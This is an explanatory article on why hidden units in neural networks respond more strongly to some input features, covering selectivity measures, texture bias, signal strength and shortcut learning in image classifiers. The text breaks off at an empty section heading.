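# Why hidden units in neural networks respond more strongly to some input features than to others

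## What it means for a hidden unit to prefer a feature

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple computing units. In an image classifier, the input is a grid of pixel values and the output is a score for each category. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units. For each input, every hidden unit produces a number, called its activation, and passes it to the next layer.

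A hidden unit in a trained network usually responds more strongly to some inputs than to others. One unit may have a high activation for red images and a low one for green images, while another may be active for dogs and inactive for furniture. Properties of the input that can vary in this way, such as colour, shape or the number of objects, are called features. Researchers often say that a unit "prefers" the features to which it responds strongly, as shorthand for this pattern of activations. Explanations of the pattern involve the strength of the signal in the input, the unit's average activity, simple image statistics such as brightness, and the gradients that shaped the unit during training. Most of the experiments use image networks or small synthetic tasks, and many measure a whole layer or the network's final output rather than a single unit.

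### How a unit computes, and how training changes it

Most of the networks in these experiments use units with a rectified linear output, or ReLU. Such a unit computes

a = max(0, w·x + b)

Here x is the list of input values, w is a list with one weight for each input value, and b is a constant called the bias. The term w·x is the sum of each input value times its weight. If w·x + b is negative, the unit outputs zero and is "off" for that input. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with no bias. A unit with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and outputs 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. A neighbouring unit with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 receives the same values, but its sum is about −3.02, so it outputs zero.

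In a convolutional network, the standard design for images until recently, a unit applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image and outputs a map of numbers. To get a single number for the unit, researchers usually average over the map.

The weights start out random. Training then compares the network's output ŷ with the target y for each training input. The difference y − ŷ is the residual, the part of the target that the network does not yet predict. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, write out what follows for a network with one hidden layer, one output and squared error. For a single training input, the rule is

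change in w = η × (y − ŷ) × v × x, if the unit is on

change in w = 0, if the unit is off

where v is the outgoing weight, which connects the unit to the output, and η is a small positive number that sets the step size. The rule comes straight from calculus. While the unit is on, a small increase in one weight raises the output by v times the matching input value, so the error ½(y − ŷ)² falls at the rate (y − ŷ) × v × x. While the unit is off, a small change in its weights has no effect on the output, and the gradient is zero. With many training inputs, the network averages these changes. The bias follows the same rule if one treats it as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

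Suppose the first unit above has an outgoing weight of 2, the residual is 0.5 and η is 0.1. The weights then change by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. The third weight changes three times as much as the first because its input value is three times as large. Given the same input again, the unit outputs 0.722 instead of 0.666. If the outgoing weight were −2, the same residual would change the weights in the opposite direction and lower the response. So the input determines the relative sizes of the weight changes, while the residual and the outgoing weight determine their direction and overall scale.

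Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, analyse ReLU networks under weight decay, a common training method that pulls all weights towards zero. If a unit outputs zero for every training input at the start of training, weight decay shrinks its weights and bias but keeps their proportions. The unit's random starting values therefore determine what it responds to in new inputs.

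In deeper networks, the product of residual and outgoing weight is replaced by a sum of error signals backpropagated through all the later units. The factor x remains, and the gradient is still zero for units that are off.

### Three quantities that go by the name of preference

Researchers use "preference", and near-synonyms such as "bias" and "reliance", for at least three quantities, each of which needs its own evidence: how strongly one unit responds to a feature, how much of the variation across a whole layer is associated with that feature, and which of two features determines the network's output when they point to different answers.

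**The response of a single unit.** The usual measure is the class selectivity index, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted from neuroscience. They run a test set through the network and average the unit's activation within each class of input. Let H be the highest of these class means and O the mean activation over all the other classes. Then

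selectivity = (H − O) / (H + O)

A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for each of nine other classes scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit with the same average activation for every class, and 1 for a unit that is active for only one class. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero, so a unit that never becomes active scores 0.

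Doubling all of a unit's activations leaves the index unchanged, but adding a constant changes it. If the unit above outputs 4 more for every input, its class means become 10 and 6 and its index falls to 0.25, although the gap between dogs and the rest is still 4. The index therefore depends partly on a unit's general level of activity. Morcos and colleagues also warn that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low index, and that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as colour. They remark that a class can be treated as a very abstract feature, but it is an assumption that findings about classes also apply to other features.

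Other indices have the same name. *Feature contamination* (2024) compares the highest class mean with the mean over all classes, including the highest, and uses absolute values in the denominator, which makes the formula usable for units whose activations can be negative. That version gives the dog unit 0.43 instead of 0.5. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) calculates its index from only the images that activate a unit most. In *ConceptTracer* (2026), selectivity is a unit's score for one concept divided by the sum of its scores for all the concepts tested, so testing fewer concepts tends to produce higher selectivity. Values from different indices are not directly comparable, and a unit can be selective by one index but not by another.

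Earlier work raised doubts about whether single units are the right thing to measure. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, studied small digit classifiers and an early image network. They compared the images that most activated individual units with those that scored highest on random weighted mixtures of units, and both sets looked equally meaningful. More recent work on much larger models makes a stronger case for measuring some single units. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, matched units across independently trained language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. As models grow, the units that recur from model to model become more selective but make up a smaller fraction of the total, while the remaining units stay less selective.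 Findings about a few striking units may therefore not apply to the typical unit.

**The share of a layer's variation.** Here the object is the full list of activations in a layer, h(x), and the measure is variance explained. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, fit a linear regression that predicts the activations from the value of a single feature. If ĥ(x) is the prediction and h̄ is the average over all inputs, then in the standard form

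R² = 1 − Σ‖h(x) − ĥ(x)‖² / Σ‖h(x) − h̄‖²

The sums run over the test inputs, and the double bars denote a vector's length, so each term adds up squared differences over all units in the layer. R² is 1 when the feature's value predicts every activation exactly, and near 0 when it predicts them no better than their average does. Lampinen and colleagues fit the regression on one set of inputs and test it on another, and they build their datasets so that the features are statistically independent. If the features were correlated, the same variation in activations could count toward both.

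Units whose outputs vary widely dominate a layer's variance because the differences are squared and summed. Suppose a layer has two units. The first outputs 10 when feature A is present and 0 when it is absent. The second outputs 1 when an independent feature B is present and 0 when it is absent. If each feature is present half the time, A explains about 99% of the layer's variance and B about 1%, even though both units have a selectivity index of 1 for their feature. If the outgoing weights are 1 for the first unit and 10 for the second, the two features also have the same effect on the output.

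Something close to this happens in trained networks. Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks on lists of 32 binary values to output an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether an odd number of four other inputs equal 1). The networks learned to output both perfectly on new data. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of this work, reports that the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one around 5%. In these networks, most single units respond to the easy feature, and even when a unit carries a signal about the hard one, the easy feature usually explains more of its variation. But each feature fully determines its own output, so neither is preferred under the third meaning of preference.

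The standard test of which feature decides a network's output presents images in which two features conflict, such as a knife with the texture of elephant skin, and records which category the network picks. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran this test on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When one version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, named either the correct shape or the correct texture, it chose shape 37.5% of the time and texture the rest. The researchers then froze the network and trained simple linear classifiers to read shape or texture from its hidden activations. Throughout the convolutional layers, these classifiers were right more often about shape (77.9%) than about texture (65.6%), where guessing would give 6.25%.

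So the network's choices favoured texture, although shape was easier to decode from its hidden layers. A classifier can decode a feature accurately from a layer even when that feature explains little of the layer's variance. The mismatch between choices and hidden layers is not general, because in ResNet-50, a deeper network, texture was also easier to decode than shape from the hidden activations (80.9% against 66.2%, before the final averaging step). Hermann and colleagues did not measure the selectivity of individual units in either network. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) argued in *Shape or Texture* that studies of texture bias had drawn conclusions about networks from experiments on the final classification, without properly testing the hidden activations.

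### What each kind of evidence can show

In a correlational study, the researcher presents inputs to the network without altering it, records activations and computes a measure such as a selectivity index or R². The result describes which responses go with which features in that set of inputs, but it can't identify the property that drives the response. For example, if the dogs in a test set are mostly brown, a unit that responds to brown will score as selective for dogs.

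A correlation also does not show that training produced the response. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that a classifier could identify colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, and shape and texture well above chance. A claim that training produced a preference therefore needs an untrained network for comparison.

Selecting units by correlation can also leave out units that are as good as the chosen ones, because units' activations often rise and fall together. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), a paper on language models, checks for this by flagging a selection as doubtful when more than about 30% of the chosen units have a correlation above 0.7 with an unselected unit.

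Interventions on the input change one feature and hold the others as constant as possible. Recolouring the brown dogs would show whether the unit responds to dogs or to brown. The result can depend on how the feature is changed, as the dispute over texture shows. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) objects to tests that force a network to choose between conflicting features. It instead suppresses shape, texture or colour one at a time, and finds that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Both designs measure the network's outputs. Measuring a single unit's activation under the same changes would show what the unit responds to, but not how it came to respond that way.

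To learn why a unit came to prefer a feature, one has to change the training data, the order of learning or the training objective, train again, and compare the results. In their 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues taught the network the hard feature first, which narrowed the gap in variance explained but did not close it. Leavitt and Morcos controlled selectivity directly by adding a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises the average selectivity index. Training depends on random choices such as the starting weights, so one run per condition is not enough; Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks with different random seeds for each setting. Changing the data or the objective also affects the entire network, and a given unit in the first run may have no counterpart in the second. This is one reason such experiments usually report averages over units or measures of a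 layer.

The last kind of intervention acts on a trained network. In ablation, the researcher switches a unit off, usually by fixing its activation at zero, and records what happens to the output. A gentler version multiplies the activation by some factor. These interventions test whether the rest of the network depends on the unit, but they can't show why the unit responds as it does. A null result is also hard to interpret because, as Leavitt and Morcos point out, several units may carry the same information, in which case removing any one of them does little. A positive result needs a control, such as the one in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, which applies the same scaling to randomly chosen units from the same layers.

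One can also intervene on a whole layer. In the easy-and-hard experiment, Lampinen and colleagues computed the average difference in the layer's activations between inputs with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This flipped the network's answer for that feature without changing its answer for the other, except when the changes were extremely large. Flipping the answer for the hard feature took a much smaller change than for the easy one. The network therefore made full use of the hard feature despite its low variance, which corresponded to a smaller distance between the activations for its two answers.

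### Why the explanations are hard to tell apart

An example shows how the four explanations can all fit the same observation. Each image is black except for one square of 50 pixels. The square's pixels have the value 200 in half of the images and 100 in the other half, and black pixels have the value 0. A unit with a weight of 0.01 for every pixel and a bias of zero responds to the bright square with 0.01 × 50 × 200 = 100 and to the dim square with 50, so it prefers the bright square in the ordinary sense of the word. Its selectivity index is (100 − 50)/(100 + 50), or one third. A regression of its activation on which square is shown has an R² of 1, because the choice of square fully determines the activation.

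| Quantity | Bright square | Dim square |
|---|---|---|
| Signal strength (value per pixel) | 200 | 100 |
| Summed brightness | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Mean activation of the unit | 100 | 50 |
| First weight change per pixel, for equal error | 200k | 100k |

In the last row, k is the product of the step size, the residual and the outgoing weight, all of which are the same for both squares. The ratio is two to one in every row.

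The signal-strength explanation is that a unit responds most to the feature that contributes the strongest signal to its input, here the square with the higher pixel values. The average-activity explanation is that a unit appears to prefer a kind of input only because that kind gives it the highest mean activation. The image-statistics explanation is that a unit tracks a simple quantity such as total brightness, and appears to prefer an object or shape only when the object or shape increases that quantity. The gradient explanation is that a unit responds most to the features that caused its largest weight changes in training. The size of those changes depends on the residual and the outgoing weight as well as the input.

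An experimenter who saw only the responses of 100 and 50 could defend any of the four. More data of the same kind would not help, because a square with the value 300 would raise every row of the table together. Telling the quantities apart requires a case in which they change differently, and small changes to the example provide several.

With weights of −0.01 and a bias of 150, the unit outputs 50 for the bright square and 100 for the dim one. The stronger signal now gets the weaker response, so signal strength can't explain the unit's preference without an account of where the weights come from. With the original weights and a bias of −50, the responses become 50 and 0. The selectivity index rises from one third to 1, although the images are the same and the responses still differ by 50. If the network already gives the right answer for the bright square, its residual there is zero, so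 only the dim square changes the weights. According to the gradient explanation, further training will then favour the dim square, at least at first.

A pure green square and a pure blue square can have the same signal strength but different perceived brightness. Their signal strength is the same if they have the same pixel value in their own colour channels. The green square still has higher luminance, because luminance is a weighted sum of red, green and blue in which green has the largest weight.

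In the example, the weights change twice as much for the bright square as for the dim one, but the response grows four times as much. When the same square appears again, each changed weight multiplies the same pixel value, so the response to the bright square has grown by 50 × 200 × 200k and the response to the dim square by 50 × 100 × 100k. Under the update rule, a difference in signal strength can therefore become a larger difference in response during training, as long as the residuals stay equal. They seldom stay equal for long, because the network also reduces its error faster on the square to which its response grows faster.

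## The view that units respond most to the strongest input signal

In the signal-strength view, a hidden unit should come to respond most to the strongest feature in its input, because the update rule includes the input x as a factor and larger input values therefore produce larger weight changes. The view works best for features that predict the target equally well. Among these, the unit responds most to the one with the larger amplitude or more pixels. But a strong signal unrelated to the target pushes the weights one way for some inputs and the opposite way for others, so the changes largely cancel.

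One advantage of this view is that researchers can measure signal strength in the data before training a network. Rival notions are harder to define. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of networks on noisy parity tasks, notes that researchers have no agreed definition of a "simple" feature and that availability is hard to define mathematically. If available features are defined as the ones networks use, availability can't explain why networks use them. Amplitude and pixel count avoid this circularity because they can be measured without reference to what a network learns.

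### An 80/20 split between two copies of one feature

Consider a linear unit, which has no bias and outputs w·x even when the sum is negative, and suppose that its activation is also the network's output. The unit receives the same feature value z through two inputs of different amplitude. The first input equals 2z, the second equals z, and the target is z. The output is

ŷ = w₁ × 2z + w₂ × z

and the update rule, with an outgoing weight of 1, gives

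change in w₁ = η × (z − ŷ) × 2z

change in w₂ = η × (z − ŷ) × z

The first change is always twice the second. If both weights start at zero, w₁ stays at exactly twice w₂, and training stops when 2w₁ + w₂ = 1. Only w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.2 meet both conditions. With z = 1 and η = 0.1, training goes as follows:

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
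| 3 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.875 |
| Limit | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

At the end, the stronger input supplies 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of the output and the weaker one 0.2. As with the bright and dim squares, amplitude counts twice because it scales both the input and its weight. For amplitudes a₁ and a₂, the stronger input's share is a₁²/(a₁² + a₂²), so an input three times as strong as the other supplies 90% of the output, and one ten times as strong supplies 99%.

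The split depends on the starting weights as well as the amplitudes. Every pair of weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero error, including 0.5 and 0, or 0 and 1. Suppose the unit starts with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.5. The residual is now 0.5 instead of 1, so training adds only 0.2 to w₁ and 0.1 to w₂, which end at 0.2 and 0.6. The weaker input then supplies 60% of the output. So the stronger input supplied more of the output in the earlier case because both weights started at zero.

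*Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) studied a tendency of linear networks to learn first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. The order in which deep nonlinear networks learned individual images correlated at 0.85 with the order in deep linear networks. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argued that networks first learn the raw features with the greatest variance. In its coloured-digit images, the colour groups account for about 25% of the variance in the pixels. That figure describes only the images, so testing the view requires changing the signal and checking whether the network's response changes with it.

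### Pixel counts and the choices of image networks

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, ran such a test. They drew ten features on black backgrounds: circles in four colours, three shapes (a square, a triangle and a plus) and three textures (banded, blocky and wavy). They divided the 45 possible pairs of features into nine datasets of five classes. Each class was one pair, such as a plus and a red circle, and every feature appeared in exactly one class of each dataset. They trained a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, on each dataset.

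Since the two features of a class always occurred together, a network could learn the class from either one. Wolff and Wolff then tested each network on all 45 pairings, including images in which the two features belonged to different classes. A feature's preference score was the number of times a network predicted that feature's class, divided by the number of times the feature appeared. They averaged the scores over five training runs.

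The score rose roughly linearly with the number of pixels in the feature. To separate size from type, the researchers put one colour, one shape and one texture in each of three size groups, with the spare colour in the middle group. When they swapped the pixel counts of the large and small groups, the preferences reversed. This is the best part of the experiment because it shows the same features losing their advantage when they had fewer pixels. Wolff and Wolff found no general preference for colour, shape or texture when pixel counts were matched.

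Wolff and Wolff also made a feature less dependable while holding the pixel counts constant. Randomly varying the blue circle's hue lowered its score. Shifting its colour towards green lowered the scores of both the blue and the green circle. The blue circle's score also fell when it appeared in only some of the images of its class. They call this a reduction in predictivity, but it mainly changes prevalence, because a blue circle that appears in half the images of one class, and in no others, still identifies the class whenever it appears. They summarise their results as preference equals signal minus noise, but this formula has no coefficients, so it can't be used to calculate how much noise cancels a given number of pixels.

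Wolff and Wolff's retest of an older experiment shows why the noise term is necessary. Earlier researchers had added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, at a position that indicated the class. A network trained on these images fell from 100% to 13% accuracy when the pixel was missing, so it had relied mainly on the pixel even though the digit covered far more of the image. Wolff and Wolff repeated the experiment with training digits that were increasingly alike. Once all the digits of a class were close to the class average, the networks classified ordinary digits fairly well without the extra pixel. Covering many pixels seems to help a feature only if it looks much the same from one image to the next.

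### A retest of texture bias

The best-known claim about feature preference in image networks is that those trained on ImageNet favour texture over shape. The claim rests on a test that uses images with conflicting shapes and textures, which Geirhos and colleagues made in 2019 by transferring textures between pictures. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) describes the test as having 1,280 images, made from 160 shape sources and 48 texture sources. The shape and texture scores exclude answers that match neither the image's shape nor its texture.

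Wolff and Wolff noticed that the transfer process spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. They used a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and changed only the test images, first masking the background and then shrinking the masked object. Shrinking should favour shape, because texture fills an area while shape lies largely along edges. Halving an object's width and height halves the length of its outline but reduces its area to a quarter.

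| Test images | Shape | Texture | Images classified as either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 78.6% | 65.8% |
| Background masked | 66.3% | 33.7% | 66.3% |
| Masked, complete shapes only | 72.8% | 27.2% | 66.5% |
| Masked, resized to 50% | 87.7% | 12.3% | 57.1% |
| Masked, resized to 25% | 89.1% | 10.9% | 42.7% |

The last column changes how to read the others. As a share of all images, shape answers rose from 14% to 44% with masking and to 50% at half size, then fell to 38% at quarter size. Texture answers fell from 52% to 22%, 7% and 5% over the same steps. Masking greatly increased shape answers, but the highest shape score in the table comes mostly from the loss of texture answers.

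Wolff and Wolff acknowledge that masking also made the object's outline stand out more, in addition to removing texture. When they faded the background from white back to the original texture, the preference for texture rose linearly, which supports their reading of the first effect, the removal of texture. However, earlier experiments that filled plain silhouettes with texture, without a textured background, still found a texture bias. Wolff and Wolff reply that silhouettes lack the contours inside an object, so part of the shape signal was missing there too.

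Later work confirmed that the background matters. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) also masked it. The masking gave ordinary networks about as much shape bias as the standard test had found in networks trained on stylised images, a method meant to teach shape. Burgert and colleagues also attribute the inflated texture signal to texture spreading into the background. In their suppression test, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture and 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting the image into small patches and shuffling them. But the shuffling was more severe. By the paper's own measures, it left less than a fifth of the shape in the image, whereas a smoothing filter similar to the one in the test left about half of the texture. The accuracy figures alone therefore don't show which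 feature the network relies on more, but they make a strong general preference for texture unlikely.

Wolff and Wolff kept the network fixed in their retest, so their result concerns how a trained network responds to stronger and weaker signals. Only their synthetic experiment provides evidence about which feature a network learns.

### When a strong signal beats a reliable one

Two features need not be equally predictive. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the stronger feature is less predictive, using artificial data in which they could set strength and predictivity separately.

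Each example belongs to a class y, which is +1 or −1, and has two feature values: z_c for the "core" feature and z_s for the "shortcut". Each value follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on y × μ. The larger μ is, the more often the sign of z matches the class, and that frequency is the feature's predictivity. A μ of 1.28 gives 90%. The noise in the two features has a correlation of 0.6. The network doesn't receive the two values directly but a list of 100 numbers,

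x = α_s × z_s × u_s + α_c × z_c × u_c

where u_s and u_c are random directions of length 1. The factor α is the feature's amplification. It stands for a larger range of values or for repetition of the feature across many inputs, and so corresponds to signal strength. The researchers also varied a second property, nesting. A nested feature passes through one or more random nonlinear layers before it enters the input, so a network has to undo more steps to recover it.

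To measure which feature a network uses, they presented 900 combinations of z_s and z_c in an even grid and recorded the decision ŷ for each. With decisions coded as +1 and −1, their measure amounts to

reliance = |average of ŷ × sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ × sign(z_c)|

A network's reliance on the shortcut is 1 if it follows only the shortcut, −1 if it follows only the core feature, and 0 if it weighs both equally. The shortcut bias is this reliance minus that of the statistically optimal classifier. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating two bell-shaped groups, gives the optimal classifier.

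Subtracting the optimal classifier's reliance makes the measure fair, but it also means that a positive shortcut bias doesn't always indicate a preference for the shortcut. With predictivities of 0.85 for the shortcut and 0.9 for the core feature, the optimal classifier's reliance is about −0.67. A network with a shortcut bias of 0.5 would still lean towards the core feature, though much less than the optimal classifier does. When the predictivities are equal, the optimal reliance is 0, so any positive bias means the network prefers the shortcut.

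Hermann and colleagues, averaging ten runs per setting, found that networks with eight ReLU layers preferred the more amplified feature (the shortcut) to the other (the core feature) when both had a predictivity of 0.9. With enough amplification, the networks could prefer the shortcut even when it was less predictive. When the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the amplification of the core feature, the bias toward it grew with the number of layers. When the two features were equally predictive and the shortcut had 32 times the amplification, networks with nonlinear units (ReLU or tanh) had a larger bias than networks with linear ones. A single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce a bias, while the matching linear networks had little.

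Even when two features had the same amplitude, networks relied more on a feature that lay directly in the input than on a nested one, which they had to recover through several layers. This result limits the signal-strength view because the features differed in how hard they were to extract. The paper's term "availability" covers more than signal strength.

The researchers repeated the test with images, following Wolff and Wolff. The colours of a circle and a square represented the two feature values. The square covered 400 pixels and the circle up to five times as many. When the two shapes were equally predictive, a ResNet-18's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the bias persisted even when the circle was less predictive.

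The same trade-off appeared in more natural pictures. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, the bird indicated the class in 99% of the training images. As Hermann and colleagues made the background more predictive, networks got worse at classifying birds on the "wrong" background, by far more than an optimal classifier would. Larger birds, missing background patches and grey backgrounds all made the networks rely more on the bird. Larger birds and missing patches change the number of informative pixels, so their effects fit the view. A grey background covers as many pixels as a coloured one, so its effect fits only if colour counts as part of the signal.

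### Why the linear networks had so little bias

A difference in data explains the apparent conflict between the linear networks and the 80/20 derivation, which showed a strong bias towards the larger input in a linear unit. The derivation used two exact copies of one feature, so infinitely many pairs of weights fit the data perfectly. The path of training determines which pair the unit learns, and that path favours the larger input.

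The two features that Hermann and colleagues use have different noise, so each carries some information that the other lacks. With squared error, this means there is a single best way to combine them. When both have a predictivity of 0.9 and their noise correlation is 0.6, the best linear prediction is about 0.26z_s + 0.26z_c. If the shortcut has twice the amplitude, a weight of 0.13 on its input gives the same prediction. The stronger input therefore ends with half the weight of the weaker one, whereas in the redundant case it ended with twice the weight.

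In both cases, the first training step from zero weights gives the stronger feature 80% of the response and the weaker one 20%. If the features are exact copies, the residual shrinks to zero while the split is still 80/20, so the weights stop changing. If they are noisy and distinct, a residual remains that the weaker feature can help to reduce, so its share grows until the split is even. A linear network whose training stopped early would still favour the stronger signal.

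The experiment by Wolff and Wolff belongs with the redundant case, because the two features of a class always appeared together in the training images. Only the path of training could lead their networks to rely more on one feature than the other. A similar explanation is plausible for the nonlinear networks of Hermann and colleagues. Although the features there are distinct, a flexible network can fit the same training examples with many different functions, so the path of training again affects which one it learns. Their experiments did not test this explanation directly, and the argument in their paper is instead based on the functions that very wide networks learn.

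### The kernel account of shortcut features

For a very wide network, training behaves approximately like regression with a fixed function k(x, x′), called the neural tangent kernel. The kernel measures how much a training step on input x′ changes the output for input x. Mathematicians can break the kernel into patterns over the inputs, called eigenfunctions, each with a number called its eigenvalue. With squared error and an initial output of zero, the part of the target that lies along pattern i disappears at the rate

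remaining error after time t = e^(−ηλt) × initial error

where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. At η = 1, a pattern with λ = 0.5 loses 90% of its error in about 4.6 units of time, and one with λ = 0.2 takes 11.5. For the two redundant inputs, the kernel is 4zz′ + zz′, and the first term, from the stronger input, is again 80% of the total.

Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to study how sensitive a network's predictions are to a small rescaling of each feature. They prove that a linear network is equally sensitive to the features, whatever their amplitudes. Under their assumptions, the linear kernel has only one pattern with a nonzero eigenvalue, so rescaling a feature changes the size of the predictions but not their form. In a ReLU network, the feature with the larger product of amplitude and μ has more influence. If two features are equally predictive, this is always the one with the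 larger amplitude. At predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the values of μ are 1.04 and 1.28, so the less predictive feature should have more influence once its amplitude is more than about 1.24 times that of the other.

The formula depends on several approximations. The network has two layers and unlimited width, the spread within each class is small, and a quadratic curve replaces the true ReLU kernel. The difference between the two features also appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, because all lower derivatives are equal. The argument gives the direction of the bias in a simplified model, but the threshold of 1.24 is not a prediction for real networks.

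Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, drop the assumption of small spread. They study linear networks on data that form clusters, where cluster k holds a share π of the data, has a mean of length m and a variance σ² in every direction. If the means are at right angles and all clusters have the same variance, their results reduce to

eigenvalue = σ² + πm²

weight in the final output = πm / (σ² + πm²)

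with a minus sign on the weight for clusters of the negative class. Suppose two "shortcut" clusters hold 40% of the data each and two exceptional clusters 10% each, all with m = 1 and σ² = 0.1. The eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.2, so the network learns the shortcut clusters faster. The final weights are 0.8 and 0.5, so the shortcut clusters also keep more influence after training. If the variance were zero, all the weights would be 1 and the imbalance would vanish.

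The lasting preference for shortcuts in Lim and colleagues' linear network does not necessarily contradict Hermann and colleagues, because the network's final weights describe the best linear function for these data, and the measure of shortcut bias subtracts this kind of optimum. Lim and colleagues' main result also concerns how much of the data a cluster holds, so it is more relevant to prevalence than to amplitude.

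The signal's amplitude is represented by m, the length of the cluster's mean. Lim and colleagues list as a limitation that eigenvalues rise with this length while the final weights scale inversely with it, so a feature's eigenvalue may be a poor guide to its influence after training. In the example, if m doubles for one shortcut cluster, its eigenvalue rises from 0.5 to 1.7 and its weight falls from 0.8 to 0.47. The response to an input at the cluster's mean, which is the weight times m, rises from 0.8 to 0.94. So a stronger signal has more effect even with a smaller weight, as in the noisy linear case.

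Lim and colleagues extended the account to ReLU networks by experiment. They defined availability as the alignment between a set of labels and the network's kernel. When they enlarged a patch in the corner of digit images from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, the availability of the patch label rose. For coloured digits, the shortcut label's availability exceeded that of the true label by about 0.10 under the usual classification loss. The evidence is weaker for natural images. For Waterbirds, the gap was 0.015, with a spread of 0.045 across five runs. Lim and colleagues had also identified the shortcut labels in natural images from the trained networks' predictions, so some agreement between those labels and the availability measure is unsurprising.

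Two further results in the paper count against a simple reading of signal strength. In one version of Waterbirds with smaller birds, the background label had lower availability than the true label, yet the network's test predictions were closer to the background label. Lim and colleagues attribute this to a second shortcut, in which the network first learned to answer "land bird" every time because most of the images showed land birds. In a dataset of dogs and cats where fur colour was the shortcut, the colour label was more available to an untrained ResNet-18, but the true label was more available to one already trained on ImageNet, even though the images, and so the signal in them, were the same for both networks.

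### From the network's choices to its units

All of this evidence concerns network outputs or kernel properties. Although the view is about hidden units, none of these studies compares the activations of individual units for a strong and a weak feature.

One experiment by Hermann and colleagues shows that a network's choices can change even when its hidden units don't. They repeated the Waterbirds manipulations on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, froze all its hidden layers and trained only a new output layer. Changes to the background again shifted the network's choices between bird and background. Because the hidden layers were frozen, the shift can't have come from units learning to respond to something else.

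The kernel account can explain a network's outputs, but it doesn't explain how a single unit acquired its preference either. In the limit of infinite width, each unit's weights barely move from their random starting values, and the output changes because a great many units each change a little.

Another difficulty is that units respond more to strong signals even before training. If a linear unit with random weights receives two independent features, one with twice the amplitude of the other, the stronger feature accounts on average for four times as much of the unit's variance as the weaker one. Comparison with an untrained network is therefore essential. Weights also have to be reported separately from responses, because in the noisy linear case the weaker input had the larger weight although the responses to the two features were equal.

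Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, show that measurements of this kind are feasible. Their data form 25 clusters, each with its own mean and its own direction that predicts the target. For each of a network's 4,096 hidden units, they computed how closely the weights align with a single cluster's mean and predictive direction. In a ReLU network, about 16% of the active units had an alignment of at least 0.9, compared with none when they randomised the directions of the weights. On average, 65% of a specialised unit's squared activation came from its own cluster, compared with the 4% expected if it were equally active for all clusters. They trained each network three times with different random seeds.

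The clusters in that experiment all had the same signal strength, so it doesn't test whether a stronger signal attracts more units. In a simplified version of the setting, Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that a unit's random starting direction determines its cluster, and that every cluster is equally likely. Work on the colour channels of maze-playing agents and on networks with two sensors tests the role of strength more closely. A direct test would double the amplitude of the directions in some of the 25 clusters, keep their predictivity and prevalence the same, and train again with many seeds. If the signal-strength view holds for units, more of them should specialise in the amplified clusters than expected by chance. If the units stay evenly divided among the clusters but the network's choices still favour the amplified ones, the preference comes from how strongly the units respond or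 how the output layer weights them, not from which features they learn.

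## The view that preference reflects average activity

A stronger input signal usually raises a unit's activation, but some units are also more active than others overall. The view that preference reflects average activity combines two claims. One is that units and features that are active more often receive more training, so preferences for them grow. The other is that some apparent preferences result from how a measure treats a unit's overall activity and would shrink under a different measure.

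Lampinen and colleagues come closest to the causal claim, although they discuss how often a feature occurs in the data, not the mean activation of units. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) come closest to the deflationary claim, arguing in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that common measures make units look more selective than they are. Neither group offers mean activation as a full explanation of unit preferences. The two claims are partial explanations, and either could be right without the other.

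### Which inputs train a unit

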